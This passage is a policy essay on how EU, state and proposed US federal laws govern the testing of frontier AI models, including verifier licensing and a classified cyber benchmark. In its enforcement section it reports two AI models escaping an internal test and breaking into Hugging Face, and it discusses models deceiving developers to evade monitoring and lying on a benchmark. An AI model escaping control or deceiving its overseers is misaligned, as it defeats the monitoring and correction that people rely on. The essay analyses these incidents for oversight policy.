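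The amendment also rewrote the clause on which standards the Commission must request. The old clause covered both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, but the new one mentions only the rules for high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke finds it unclear how much of the old clause the new one replaces. The Commission may therefore no longer have an express duty to request a standard for general-purpose models. If one is published, developers who follow it would still earn a presumption of conformity. Until then, they can keep relying on the Code.

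## California, New York and Illinois: developers publish their own methods

California lets each developer write its own code, unlike the EU, which relies on one written by outside experts. Under the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2025 law usually called SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois have since copied most of the law's wording.

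The laws apply mainly to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model above the 10²⁶ compute threshold. They define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

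### What a developer has to publish

The California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025), the main section of SB 53, lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including protection against theft of the model and the response to incidents. Its most important requirement on evaluation is that the developer describe how it approaches "[d]efining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify dangerous capabilities. The section doesn't specify tasks, a number of attempts, a maximum error or the tools a model should have during a test. A framework must also cover national and international standards and industry best practices, but the developer only has to describe its approach to incorporating them.

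One developer's framework could promise ten attempts at each of the forty practice networks, and extra safeguards for any model that breaks into ten or more. Another developer's could promise the same safeguards at the same threshold, but only one attempt at each network. As before, a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts would break into about sixteen networks in the first company's test and two in the second's. Both frameworks cover the required topic, and the second company could release the model without the extra safeguards and still follow its own framework.

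When the developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. It also sends California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally. It can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the full versions for five years.

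The law bans developers from making false or materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might let the state challenge a weak method indirectly. If the second company announced that its model couldn't attack networks, the state could argue that one attempt per network was no basis for that claim. But the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and a careful company would report only that the model had broken into two of forty networks.

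### New York's extra detail and Illinois's audits

Only California's framework duty is in force in December 2026. The three laws compare as follows:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail" how it "handles" the same topics | Same as California |
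| Required outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Review of the framework | At least yearly | At least yearly | At least yearly |
| After a material change | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | Same | Same |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones | Same as New York |

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not define "in detail" (New York State Assembly, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). But a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and the Act lets that office consider further publication requirements. The office could perhaps require each framework to state how many attempts a model gets and which score triggers a safeguard, while letting the developer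 choose both numbers.

Legislators in all three states considered requiring outside scrutiny. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that New York's bill first included this requirement but dropped it after fierce opposition. California's legislature added one in July 2025 and removed it before final passage. Illinois kept its version and became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

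Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of published documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A developer that declined to post its audit, as some New York City employers did, would face a penalty.

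The Illinois auditor checks compliance with the law's section on frameworks, which includes the duty to follow the framework. An auditor who found that the second company had made its one attempt per network, as promised, would have to report that it had complied on that point. The auditor might well consider the test useless, but the report isn't required to include an opinion on that.

### The argument for "trust but verify"

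Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and commissioned a study of what to do instead. That study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) develop the argument and apply it to SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment.

They start from what they call an evidence dilemma. Legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, but those who wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Developers hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own methods and requires them to disclose the evidence behind them. Officials check the companies' claims, and legislators later use what everyone has learned to write better rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise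 argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

The history of AI benchmarks supports the first half of this argument. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified five months after Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

Holding developers to the methods they publish depends on whether officials can check what developers do. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California's law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's whistleblower protections may prove valuable, but an employee is more likely to report a broken promise than a weak test that the company openly promised to use.

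Singer and colleagues concede that California needs stronger evaluation and better information about serious incidents. Several have since joined organizations with a stake in the law. One works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised the project, is now at OpenAI.

### What OpenAI disclosed in its framework

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under SB 53 and summarizes how the company meets the EU's Code of Practice. The document sorts dangerous capabilities into tiers. A model is in the top tier for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

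OpenAI says it compares test scores with levels set in advance, but its chapter on risk assessment doesn't give those levels or name the tests. It also considers other evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model, and its final decision reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An outsider therefore can't repeat the assessment, and would have trouble showing that OpenAI had departed from its method.

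Legislators could still take two practices from OpenAI's framework and put them in a statute without naming a test. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as showing the least a model can do, because people may later find ways to get more out of it. It also says it has placed models above a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had reached it. But the framework gives legislators no guidance on how many attempts are enough, or whose tests find the most.

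The law may also encourage developers to make vague promises. xAI's framework of August 2025 contained an unusually precise one, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' promises. xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. Anyone could see the conflict because xAI had named a test and a number. SB 53 wasn't yet in force, but a developer now risks a penalty for breaking such a precise promise, so it is safer to promise holistic judgment.

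Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic also published a separate document to satisfy the law, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which is legally binding but less detailed than its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher calls the binding document significantly thinner and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. Two companies are weak evidence of a trend, and a company may want a short legal document for other reasons. The phrase "in detail" in New York's law gives the state's officials at least some basis for demanding more.

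### Revising a framework

Before OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new version OpenAI would consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate precautions, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI also stopped using the framework to manage the risk that models could manipulate people politically, and said it would rely instead on its terms of service and on monitoring users.

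SB 53 would have done little to prevent this. If the law had already applied to that document, OpenAI would have had to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it would not have needed anyone's approval. Nothing in the law's section on frameworks prohibits a developer from weakening its own. The developer that promised ten attempts per network could likewise switch to one after seeing a bad result. It would have to justify the change honestly, but it might be able to say truthfully that testing took too long.

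The revision supports Carnegie's claim that disclosure produces evidence. Because OpenAI published the change, Fortune could report it a day later, and legislators could learn that a company's limits may depend on its competitors. If a statute applied the same limit to every developer, a company could not use its competitors as an excuse to change its own.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, shows another way around the law. It dropped the commitment to pause development if the company couldn't meet its safety thresholds. SB 53 was already in force, but Anthropic had designated the thinner document as its legal framework. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions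 under that pressure.

Karnofsky's account complicates the case for stricter rules, because a developer that runs its own tests has less reason to find a danger if finding it means stopping work. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards for such a model even during development, but it didn't require the company to abandon the model. If it had, OpenAI might have been slower to announce the result. A regulator that wants both candid results and strict consequences would probably need testers who don't work for the developer.

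### Enforcement up to December 2026

Only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, as the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) explains, and no enforcement action appears to have become public by early December 2026. The maximum penalty for one violation equals about 26 minutes of Anthropic's revenue, at the yearly rate of $20 billion that Gallagher cites. A lawsuit could hurt a company much more by damaging its reputation, but only if the state can prove a breach.

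In February, the Midas Project made the first public accusation, saying that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI was treating the model as the first with "High" cyber capability, which the group thought should also have triggered protections against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research. OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous" and that those protections applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods. Gallagher reports that OpenAI had no robust way to measure that ability. OpenAI wrote the rule, chose how to test whether its condition was met, and was the first to interpret it.

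The same month, Google released an updated version of a Gemini 3 mode called Deep Think that scored 84.6% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said that the earlier model's evaluations applied, and later said that it had done additional ones. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer substantially modifies a model, but the developer describes in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial.

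The law also didn't cover the most serious incident so far. In late July, two OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Under the three states' shared definition, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

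OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway. In August it said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), the proposal would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information.

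The incident therefore produced evidence for a better rule, but through a voluntary disclosure. In 2027, California's emergency office will begin publishing yearly summaries that combine and anonymize the details of incidents. New York's will follow in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Under the current definition, California's first summary doesn't have to include the Hugging Face break-in.

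## Federal proposals: licensed verifiers, government testers and a classified benchmark

The state laws make developers publish their methods, but they don't require anyone outside the company to judge whether those methods are good enough. Even the Illinois auditor checks only whether a developer does what it promised. Bills in Congress would have licensed private verifiers or government evaluators inside the companies make that judgment. None had become law by early December 2026. Meanwhile, President Trump's administration has turned to a classified test of cyber abilities and a voluntary accord under which developers hire auditors.

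### What a verifier would have to submit

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the first of these bills, the FRONTIER Act, with four colleagues on July 23, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that likes the new bill, says the bill grew out of a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that drew heavy criticism for overriding state laws.

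The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by size. Every developer with a model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model. A "large" developer must also publish a framework, much as in California, and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. Only a "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must retain an independent verification organization (IVO), which judges whether the framework and the safeguards are adequate. For example, if a company promises to give a model only one attempt per practice network and does so, the IVO could still find that one attempt is too few.

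To get a license, a would-be verifier submits a plan to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan sets out the benchmarks, metrics and methods the verifier will use, how it will update them, how it will prescribe fixes and check on them, and who will do the work. The Under Secretary can consult expert panels, and can grant the license only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate.

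This puts the method in a new place, the verifier's approved plan. If that plan includes forty practice networks and ten attempts at each, the verifier must follow that procedure, but it isn't written into any statute or regulation, and a competitor can use a different one. The Under Secretary can narrow the range of permitted procedures, because the bill also orders regulations on "minimum requirements for assessments".

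Once hired, the verifier can see unredacted records and must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't withhold an unfavorable one. If the verifier learns something that invalidates an earlier favorable finding, it must report that within seven days.

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year after the first license to retain a verifier. Even if the Under Secretary licensed someone on the day the rules came out, the first report might not arrive until two years after the bill became law.

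The rule for adjusting the compute threshold is also flawed. The Under Secretary must set the threshold at the level that best captures dangerous models, taking efficiency advances into account, but may only raise it. Those advances are a reason to lower it, because they let developers build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

The verifier has to decide whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. On a simple reading, a model is acceptable if

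B > p × L

where B is the anticipated benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe with the safeguards in place, and L is the loss it would cause. This is a safety threshold, so it doesn't settle how reliable the evidence for B, p and L has to be.

The case for such a threshold is reasonable, since no developer could prove that a model poses no risk at all, and drug regulators also approve medicines with dangerous side effects when the benefits are greater. But a patient who takes a drug gets both the benefit and the side effects, while a model's benefits go mainly to its developer and users and a catastrophe could hit anyone. Drug companies also measure benefits in clinical trials, whereas a verifier would have to forecast the benefits of a model that may not be on sale yet.

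The inequality also permits things that its sponsors probably didn't intend. Suppose a model is worth $3 billion a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing $150 billion in damage. It passes, because the expected loss is $1.5 billion a year. A $10 million safeguard that halved the chance of catastrophe would save $750 million a year in expected losses, but the definition doesn't require it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. A model worth $30 billion a year would pass with any yearly chance of the same damage below 20%.

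The problem is starker when the harm includes deaths. The bill, like the state laws, sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it assesses safety rules, so 60 deaths would be valued at about $780 million. A verifier who applied that figure mechanically would have to pass the $3 billion model even if it were certain to contribute to 60 deaths a year. The definition doesn't rule this out, though I doubt any verifier's conscience would allow it.

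### Two approved verifiers and one model

Suppose the Under Secretary licenses two verifiers, Alder and Birch, whose plans both use the forty practice networks. They assess the same model, which breaks into any given network in 5% of its attempts. Alder gives the model ten attempts at each network and Birch gives it 59.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per network | 10 | 59 |
| Networks broken into | 16 | 38 |
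| Estimated yearly chance of a catastrophe | 1% | 3% |
| Loss if it happens | $150 billion | $150 billion |
| Expected yearly loss | $1.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Anticipated yearly benefit | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| Verdict | Acceptable | Not acceptable |

The verifiers disagree about the benefits because Alder counts everything customers gain from the model, while Birch counts only what they gain beyond an older model that is already on the market and can't attack networks. Both approaches are defensible, and the bill doesn't specify which to use.

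Alder and Birch differ in both their tests and their views of the benefits, and either difference alone is enough to make them disagree, so making them run the same test wouldn't settle the matter. If Birch adopted Alder's ten attempts and 1% estimate, its expected loss would fall to $1.5 billion, which is still more than the $1 billion benefit it expects. If Birch instead kept its own test and adopted Alder's view of the benefits, the $3 billion benefit would still be less than the $4.5 billion expected loss.

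Inferring a yearly chance of catastrophe from the number of networks broken is weaker still. Nobody has the data to say whether 16 broken networks imply a 1% chance or a 0.01% chance, so two verifiers with identical test results could give estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements could fairly easily set the number of attempts and the way to count benefits, but they couldn't supply the missing data.

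The section on verification doesn't oblige a developer that receives an unfavorable verdict to carry out the recommendations or hold the model back. The developer must tell the verifier within 14 days what it has done or plans to do about the recommendations, and the verifier has a week to say whether that is enough. The developer must then report to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the verifier's assessment.

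A verifier must refer any "imminent catastrophic risk" posed by a model to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model provisionally for 45 days and, after a full finding, for renewable periods of 90 days, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material. Under that wording, Birch could argue that a 3% yearly chance is already a present risk, while Alder would send no referral.

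The emergency section also gives the Secretary a reason not to publish methods. If the Secretary has published methods that bear on the danger, the Secretary must apply them before making a full finding. A Secretary who wanted more freedom could avoid this requirement by publishing nothing, even though publishing would help developers prepare and help outsiders check the result.

### How a verifier could lose its license

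The bill addresses lock-in by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's license on finding that technology has made the verifier's methods obsolete. A verifier that still relied on SWE-bench Verified could plausibly lose its license.

Verifiers have some room to avoid this. A verifier that departs from its approved plan loses its license only if the departure materially impairs its work, so one that replaced an outdated test with a harder one should be safe. Makers of air-quality instruments have less freedom to modify an approved design. But revocation is a drastic remedy. If only three verifiers exist and all use the same aging benchmark, revoking their licenses would leave developers with nobody to hire. The Under Secretary would do better to use the power to write rules on corrective action, and order the verifiers to change the test.

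A verifier must also lose its license if models it has verified fail to achieve acceptable levels of mitigation. It can keep the license by showing that it spotted the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but also a reason to list every conceivable weakness so that they can later show they reported it.

The threat's strength depends on how the Under Secretary learns that a model was unsafe. If officials wait for a catastrophe, a lenient verifier has little to fear, because a model with a 1% yearly chance of causing one has a 90% chance of going ten years without doing so. Officials could act earlier, on near misses or a second assessment, but they would then have to weigh benefits against risks themselves and face the same disagreements as Alder and Birch.

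### Choosing a lenient verifier

Under the July bill, the developer picks and pays its own verifier, which raises the fear that it will shop for a lenient one. Suppose five verifiers each have a 20% chance of passing a model that ought to fail, and their errors are independent. There is then a 67% chance that at least one would pass it.

The bill blocks the crudest form of shopping, in which a company commissions five assessments and publishes the best, because the government receives every report as soon as the company does. But before commissioning any assessment, a company can learn from public reports, or by asking, that Alder gives ten attempts and Birch gives 59. The section on verification sets no minimum term for a verifier's engagement and doesn't restrict switching.

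Competition could make this worse because the market would be so small. With about five customers, a verifier that lost one for being strict would lose perhaps a fifth of its potential market. The bill requires rules on conflicts of interest, and the federal government's auditors would report each year on whether verifiers are independent. The bill bans payment by results for the annual compliance audit, but leaves the verifier's fee to the rules.

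The bill would also make a licensed verifier immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, unless the verifier's willful misconduct causes death or serious physical injury. The plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that followed the rules could not, as a matter of law, have committed willful misconduct. The immunity has a practical purpose, since insurers would be reluctant to cover a small firm against a $150 billion loss. But it leaves licensing as almost the only way to hold a verifier to account.

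The best evidence on how to fix such a market comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

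A smokestack reading is easier to recheck than a judgment about catastrophic risk, but the same design would fit the FRONTIER Act. The Act already lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings. Congress could add random assignment of verifiers to developers and pay the verifiers from a fee on developers. Verifiers could then compete on methods without having to win the approval of the companies they judge.

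### Trahan's revision and the two rival bills

On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revision with two newer proposals. The revision still relies on independent verifiers. Obernolte has not formally joined it. It doesn't override stronger state laws, whereas the July bill would have barred states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier models.

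The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which has since become a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 as part of a legislative package.

| | FRONTIER (July) | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Licensed verifiers | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
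| How government can stop a model | Emergency order | Power to block dangerous models | Refuse approval before release | Block release, or emergency order |
| Stronger state laws | Bars new ones | Allows them | Allows them | Allows them |

Hashim and colleagues call the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three current proposals, with no binding federal safety standards. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes as much weaker than the July bill.

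MONITOR gives the evaluation more force, because a developer can't release an advanced model until the government approves it. This resembles how medicines are approved, and Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had already praised the idea of independent monitors who work inside AI companies and report on risks, and wanted a law requiring every company to accept them.

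The choice of method matters more when a release needs approval. Under the July FRONTIER Act, Alder's leniency would mainly affect what the public reads about a model. If an official relied on Alder's report to approve a release, that leniency would determine whether the model reached the public. Both sides would then have more reason to fight over the number of attempts, and a developer would have more reason to look for a lenient verifier.

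The SAFE AI draft goes further. Government evaluators would test models before a company released them or used them internally, and models would have to meet government safety standards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also impose limits on how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or on what goes into developing them.

A limit on growth would need a measure that stays comparable from one model to the next, and AI tests don't do this well. For example, OpenAI's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose eightfold from July to September on the standard set-up, or almost thirteenfold if the September score comes from the adapted set-up. Once scores approach 100%, they can't show further growth. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to check but would miss progress from better techniques.

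Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed. Hashim and colleagues consider this the bill's biggest problem, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. The delay is also a reason not to put a test in the statute, since models could beat the test before the law took effect.

### The case for government testers

If the state employs the testers, developers can't choose who tests them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there are now only about five frontier laboratories, and suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch.

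This looks feasible. Suppose five developers each release six models a year, and a team of five spends 20 business days on each model, the period that the EU's Code of Practice treats as usually sufficient. The work would take 3,000 person-days a year, or about 14 full-time evaluators. Covering four kinds of danger with separate teams would take about 55. Testing models before internal use and writing new tests would require more. The agency would still be modest by federal standards, and the difficulty would be hiring people whom the laboratories also want.

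The institute also warns that a rule requiring CAISI's assessment before release would be only as effective as the agency's capacity allows. If CAISI had seven evaluators for work that needs 14, it would have to delay releases or do half the testing. Political pressure would probably favor cutting the testing.

The disagreement between Alder and Birch would still arise under government testing, but colleagues would settle it within their office before anyone outside heard of it. With two private verifiers, the public might at least learn that competent people had reached opposite verdicts on the same model.

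It would also leave the choice of methods to fewer people. Hashim and colleagues report that all three proposals put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which needed only an internal order to ban noise in census statistics. The Secretary might restrict government evaluators' methods in the same way. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and could press them to restrict verifiers' methods too. But the Under Secretary would have to reject or revoke verifiers' plans one by one, or write a regulation and take public comments. These requirements offer little protection, but more than the Census Bureau had.

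### Freezing a test and setting a standard

Fathom, an organization that campaigns for independent verification, argues against putting a method in the statute. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, says that AI is hard to measure and moves faster than any law can. He thinks writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", and he wants a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes.

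The record of AI benchmarks supports Freedman's argument about freezing evaluation methods. His case for the market is weaker, because the July bill does little to make verifiers accountable for outcomes. The bill protects them from nearly all lawsuits, and real catastrophes would be too rare to show which verifiers are good. Competition improves a product when buyers want quality and can recognize it, but the buyers here are developers, who may want a quick and favorable report.

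Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) bases its case on AI companies' conflict of interest. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and at least 17 other organizations, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, ask for mandatory, independent audits and for binding safety standards set by "the government, not AI companies". They argue that companies have released products that endanger users and haven't been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models.

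These two positions conflict less than they seem to. The letter doesn't propose that Congress write tasks or scoring rules into law, and Freedman's objection to frozen rules doesn't apply to a standard such as a required 95% chance of revealing a skill the model shows one time in twenty. Birch would meet that standard and Alder wouldn't. Verifiers could still compete on how to meet it.

They do disagree about who should decide how much danger is too much. The July bill leaves that decision to verifiers, guided by a single sentence about benefits and risks, while ARI would leave it to the government. ARI has the better argument here. Verifiers may know more than officials about running tests, but they have no special authority to decide how many deaths a useful model may risk, and voters can't remove them. A government standard would still need regular revision, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors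 seem aware of this. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises a bill that adapts as the technology changes.

### The classified cyber benchmark

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 takes another approach, with a classified benchmark for models' cyber abilities. Keeping the tasks secret prevents developers from training models to fail them, and it keeps realistic attack tasks from criminals who could use them.

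Keeping the test tasks secret only partly prevents gaming, because a company that knows roughly what the test covers can still train on similar tasks. To keep the tasks off the developer's computers, evaluators would also need to run a copy of the model on government machines. They would then have to rebuild whatever memory and tools the developer provides, and a poor imitation would lower the model's score.

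Hidden mistakes are the bigger danger. Suppose a model solves 30 of 40 secret tasks and the government sets the threshold for dangerous capability at 28, but four of the solved tasks gave away the answer through a set-up error, so the correct score is 26. The developer could find the error and protest if the test were public, but with a secret test it learns only that its model was rated dangerous. People know about the set-up error in the UK institute's hardest network test only because the institute published it.

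The body that sets the classified test also judges the result. The EPA does both for factory chimneys, but a cement maker can hire someone to repeat the EPA's test. When the test is secret, officials who disliked a company could choose harder tasks for it or change the passing threshold after seeing its score, and the company would have trouble proving it. Officials who wanted a model released could do the opposite.

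Several safeguards would reduce this risk without revealing the tasks. One office could write the test and another could judge the results. Reviewers with security clearances, chosen by neither office, could check the tasks for errors. Before using the test, the government could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code computed from the files that reveals nothing about their contents but changes if anyone alters one character. A court or an inspector could later check that officials had used the same tasks and the same danger line throughout.

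### Auditors by December 31

The administration is also relying on a voluntary accord from September 2026. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. That is much faster than any proposal in Congress, and the auditors could start work more than a year before the first verifier under a FRONTIER Act.

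A deadline for hiring a safety auditor leaves open what the auditor will measure. One auditor might check the developer's records to confirm that it made the promised ten attempts at each practice network. Another might run the attempts again with better tools. A third might accept the test results and ask whether the safeguards are strong enough for a model that breaks into sixteen networks. All three could truthfully report that they had audited the model's safety, but only the third would have said whether it should be released.

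Without a statute, auditors need no license and have no official plan to follow, so much of what they do depends on their contracts. A developer could limit what an auditor sees, or hire one whose methods it knows it will pass. ARI made the general point in a letter the same month that voluntary commitments cover only what companies allow.

The administration's most useful request would be for auditors to disclose their methods. If each auditor published how many attempts it gave a model, which safeguards it switched off, what tools it used and what it couldn't examine, outsiders could see whether two favorable audits meant the same thing. Officials could also ask two auditors to assess the same model independently. Their disagreements would give Congress its first real evidence of how far competent evaluators differ, which it now has to guess when deciding how much of the method to leave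 to them.

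## How courts would review a fixed method and an open standard

A developer could lose billions of dollars if the government blocked its model, so it would probably sue. Suppose a federal regulator gives a model ten attempts at each of the forty practice networks. The model returns the hidden file from sixteen of them, and the regulator blocks the model's release. In seven of the sixteen, however, the model got in through an accidental flaw in the network instead of the planted weakness, so its score would be nine without them.

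The developer's best arguments depend on which of three imaginary statutes applies:

- The named-test statute lists the forty tasks in an annex, requires ten attempts at each, and counts a task as solved "if any run returns the hidden file". The regulator may block a model that solves ten or more.
- The standard-only statute requires a test with at least a 95% chance of revealing any task that the model can solve one time in twenty. The regulator may block a model if testing shows that it "can break into ordinary company networks".
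- The delegating statute orders the regulator to name a test and a blocking score by regulation, and to update both every year.

In each case the developer asks a federal court to set the order aside under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law that governs most challenges to federal agencies. The developer generally has to show that the order was unlawful, and the regulator has to point to evidence it had when it acted.

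### Seven disputed break-ins

Under the named-test statute, the developer would gain little by arguing that the test is a poor guide to danger, because Congress chose the test and courts uphold economic legislation if lawmakers could have had any rational basis for it. The developer would have a stronger argument that the regulator ran a different test. If the annex describes networks with one weakness each, and the regulator's staff added seven more by installing outdated software, the developer could argue that those weren't the networks in the annex. The regulator would reply that any run that returns the file counts under the statute, however the model got it.

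Under the standard-only statute, the two sides would argue about evidence. The regulator's ten attempts per task fall short of the standard, but that probably wouldn't help the developer. A more sensitive test would have found more break-ins, and the APA requires courts to consider whether an error did any harm. The accidental flaws matter more, but the standard limits only how often a test may miss a skill, not how often it may raise a false alarm. The developer would therefore have to rely on the APA's general ban on arbitrary decisions.

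The Supreme Court explained that ban in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a 1983 case about airbags and automatic seatbelts. An agency must examine the relevant data and connect them rationally to its decision. It acts arbitrarily if it has "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem". A regulator would probably win if it had noticed the seven flaws and explained that real networks are full of accidental flaws too. If it hadn't noticed them, it would probably lose, but it could then reconsider and issue the same order with a better explanation.

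Under the delegating statute, the developer could challenge both the regulation that names the test and the way the regulator applied it. If the regulation specifies how to count accidental flaws, the dispute would mostly be about whether the regulator had good reasons for that rule and answered the objections it received.

| | Named test | Standard only | Agency names the test |
|---|---|---|---|
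| Developer's best argument | The regulator didn't run the test in the annex | The regulator ignored the flaws | The regulation was badly reasoned, or the regulator didn't follow it |
| What the regulator must support | It followed the annex and the model solved ten tasks | The test was adequate and the result shows danger | The regulation was reasonable and it followed the regulation |
| Who decides whether the seven count | The judge | The regulator, if it gives good reasons | The regulator, in the regulation |

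### Loper Bright and the meaning of "solved"

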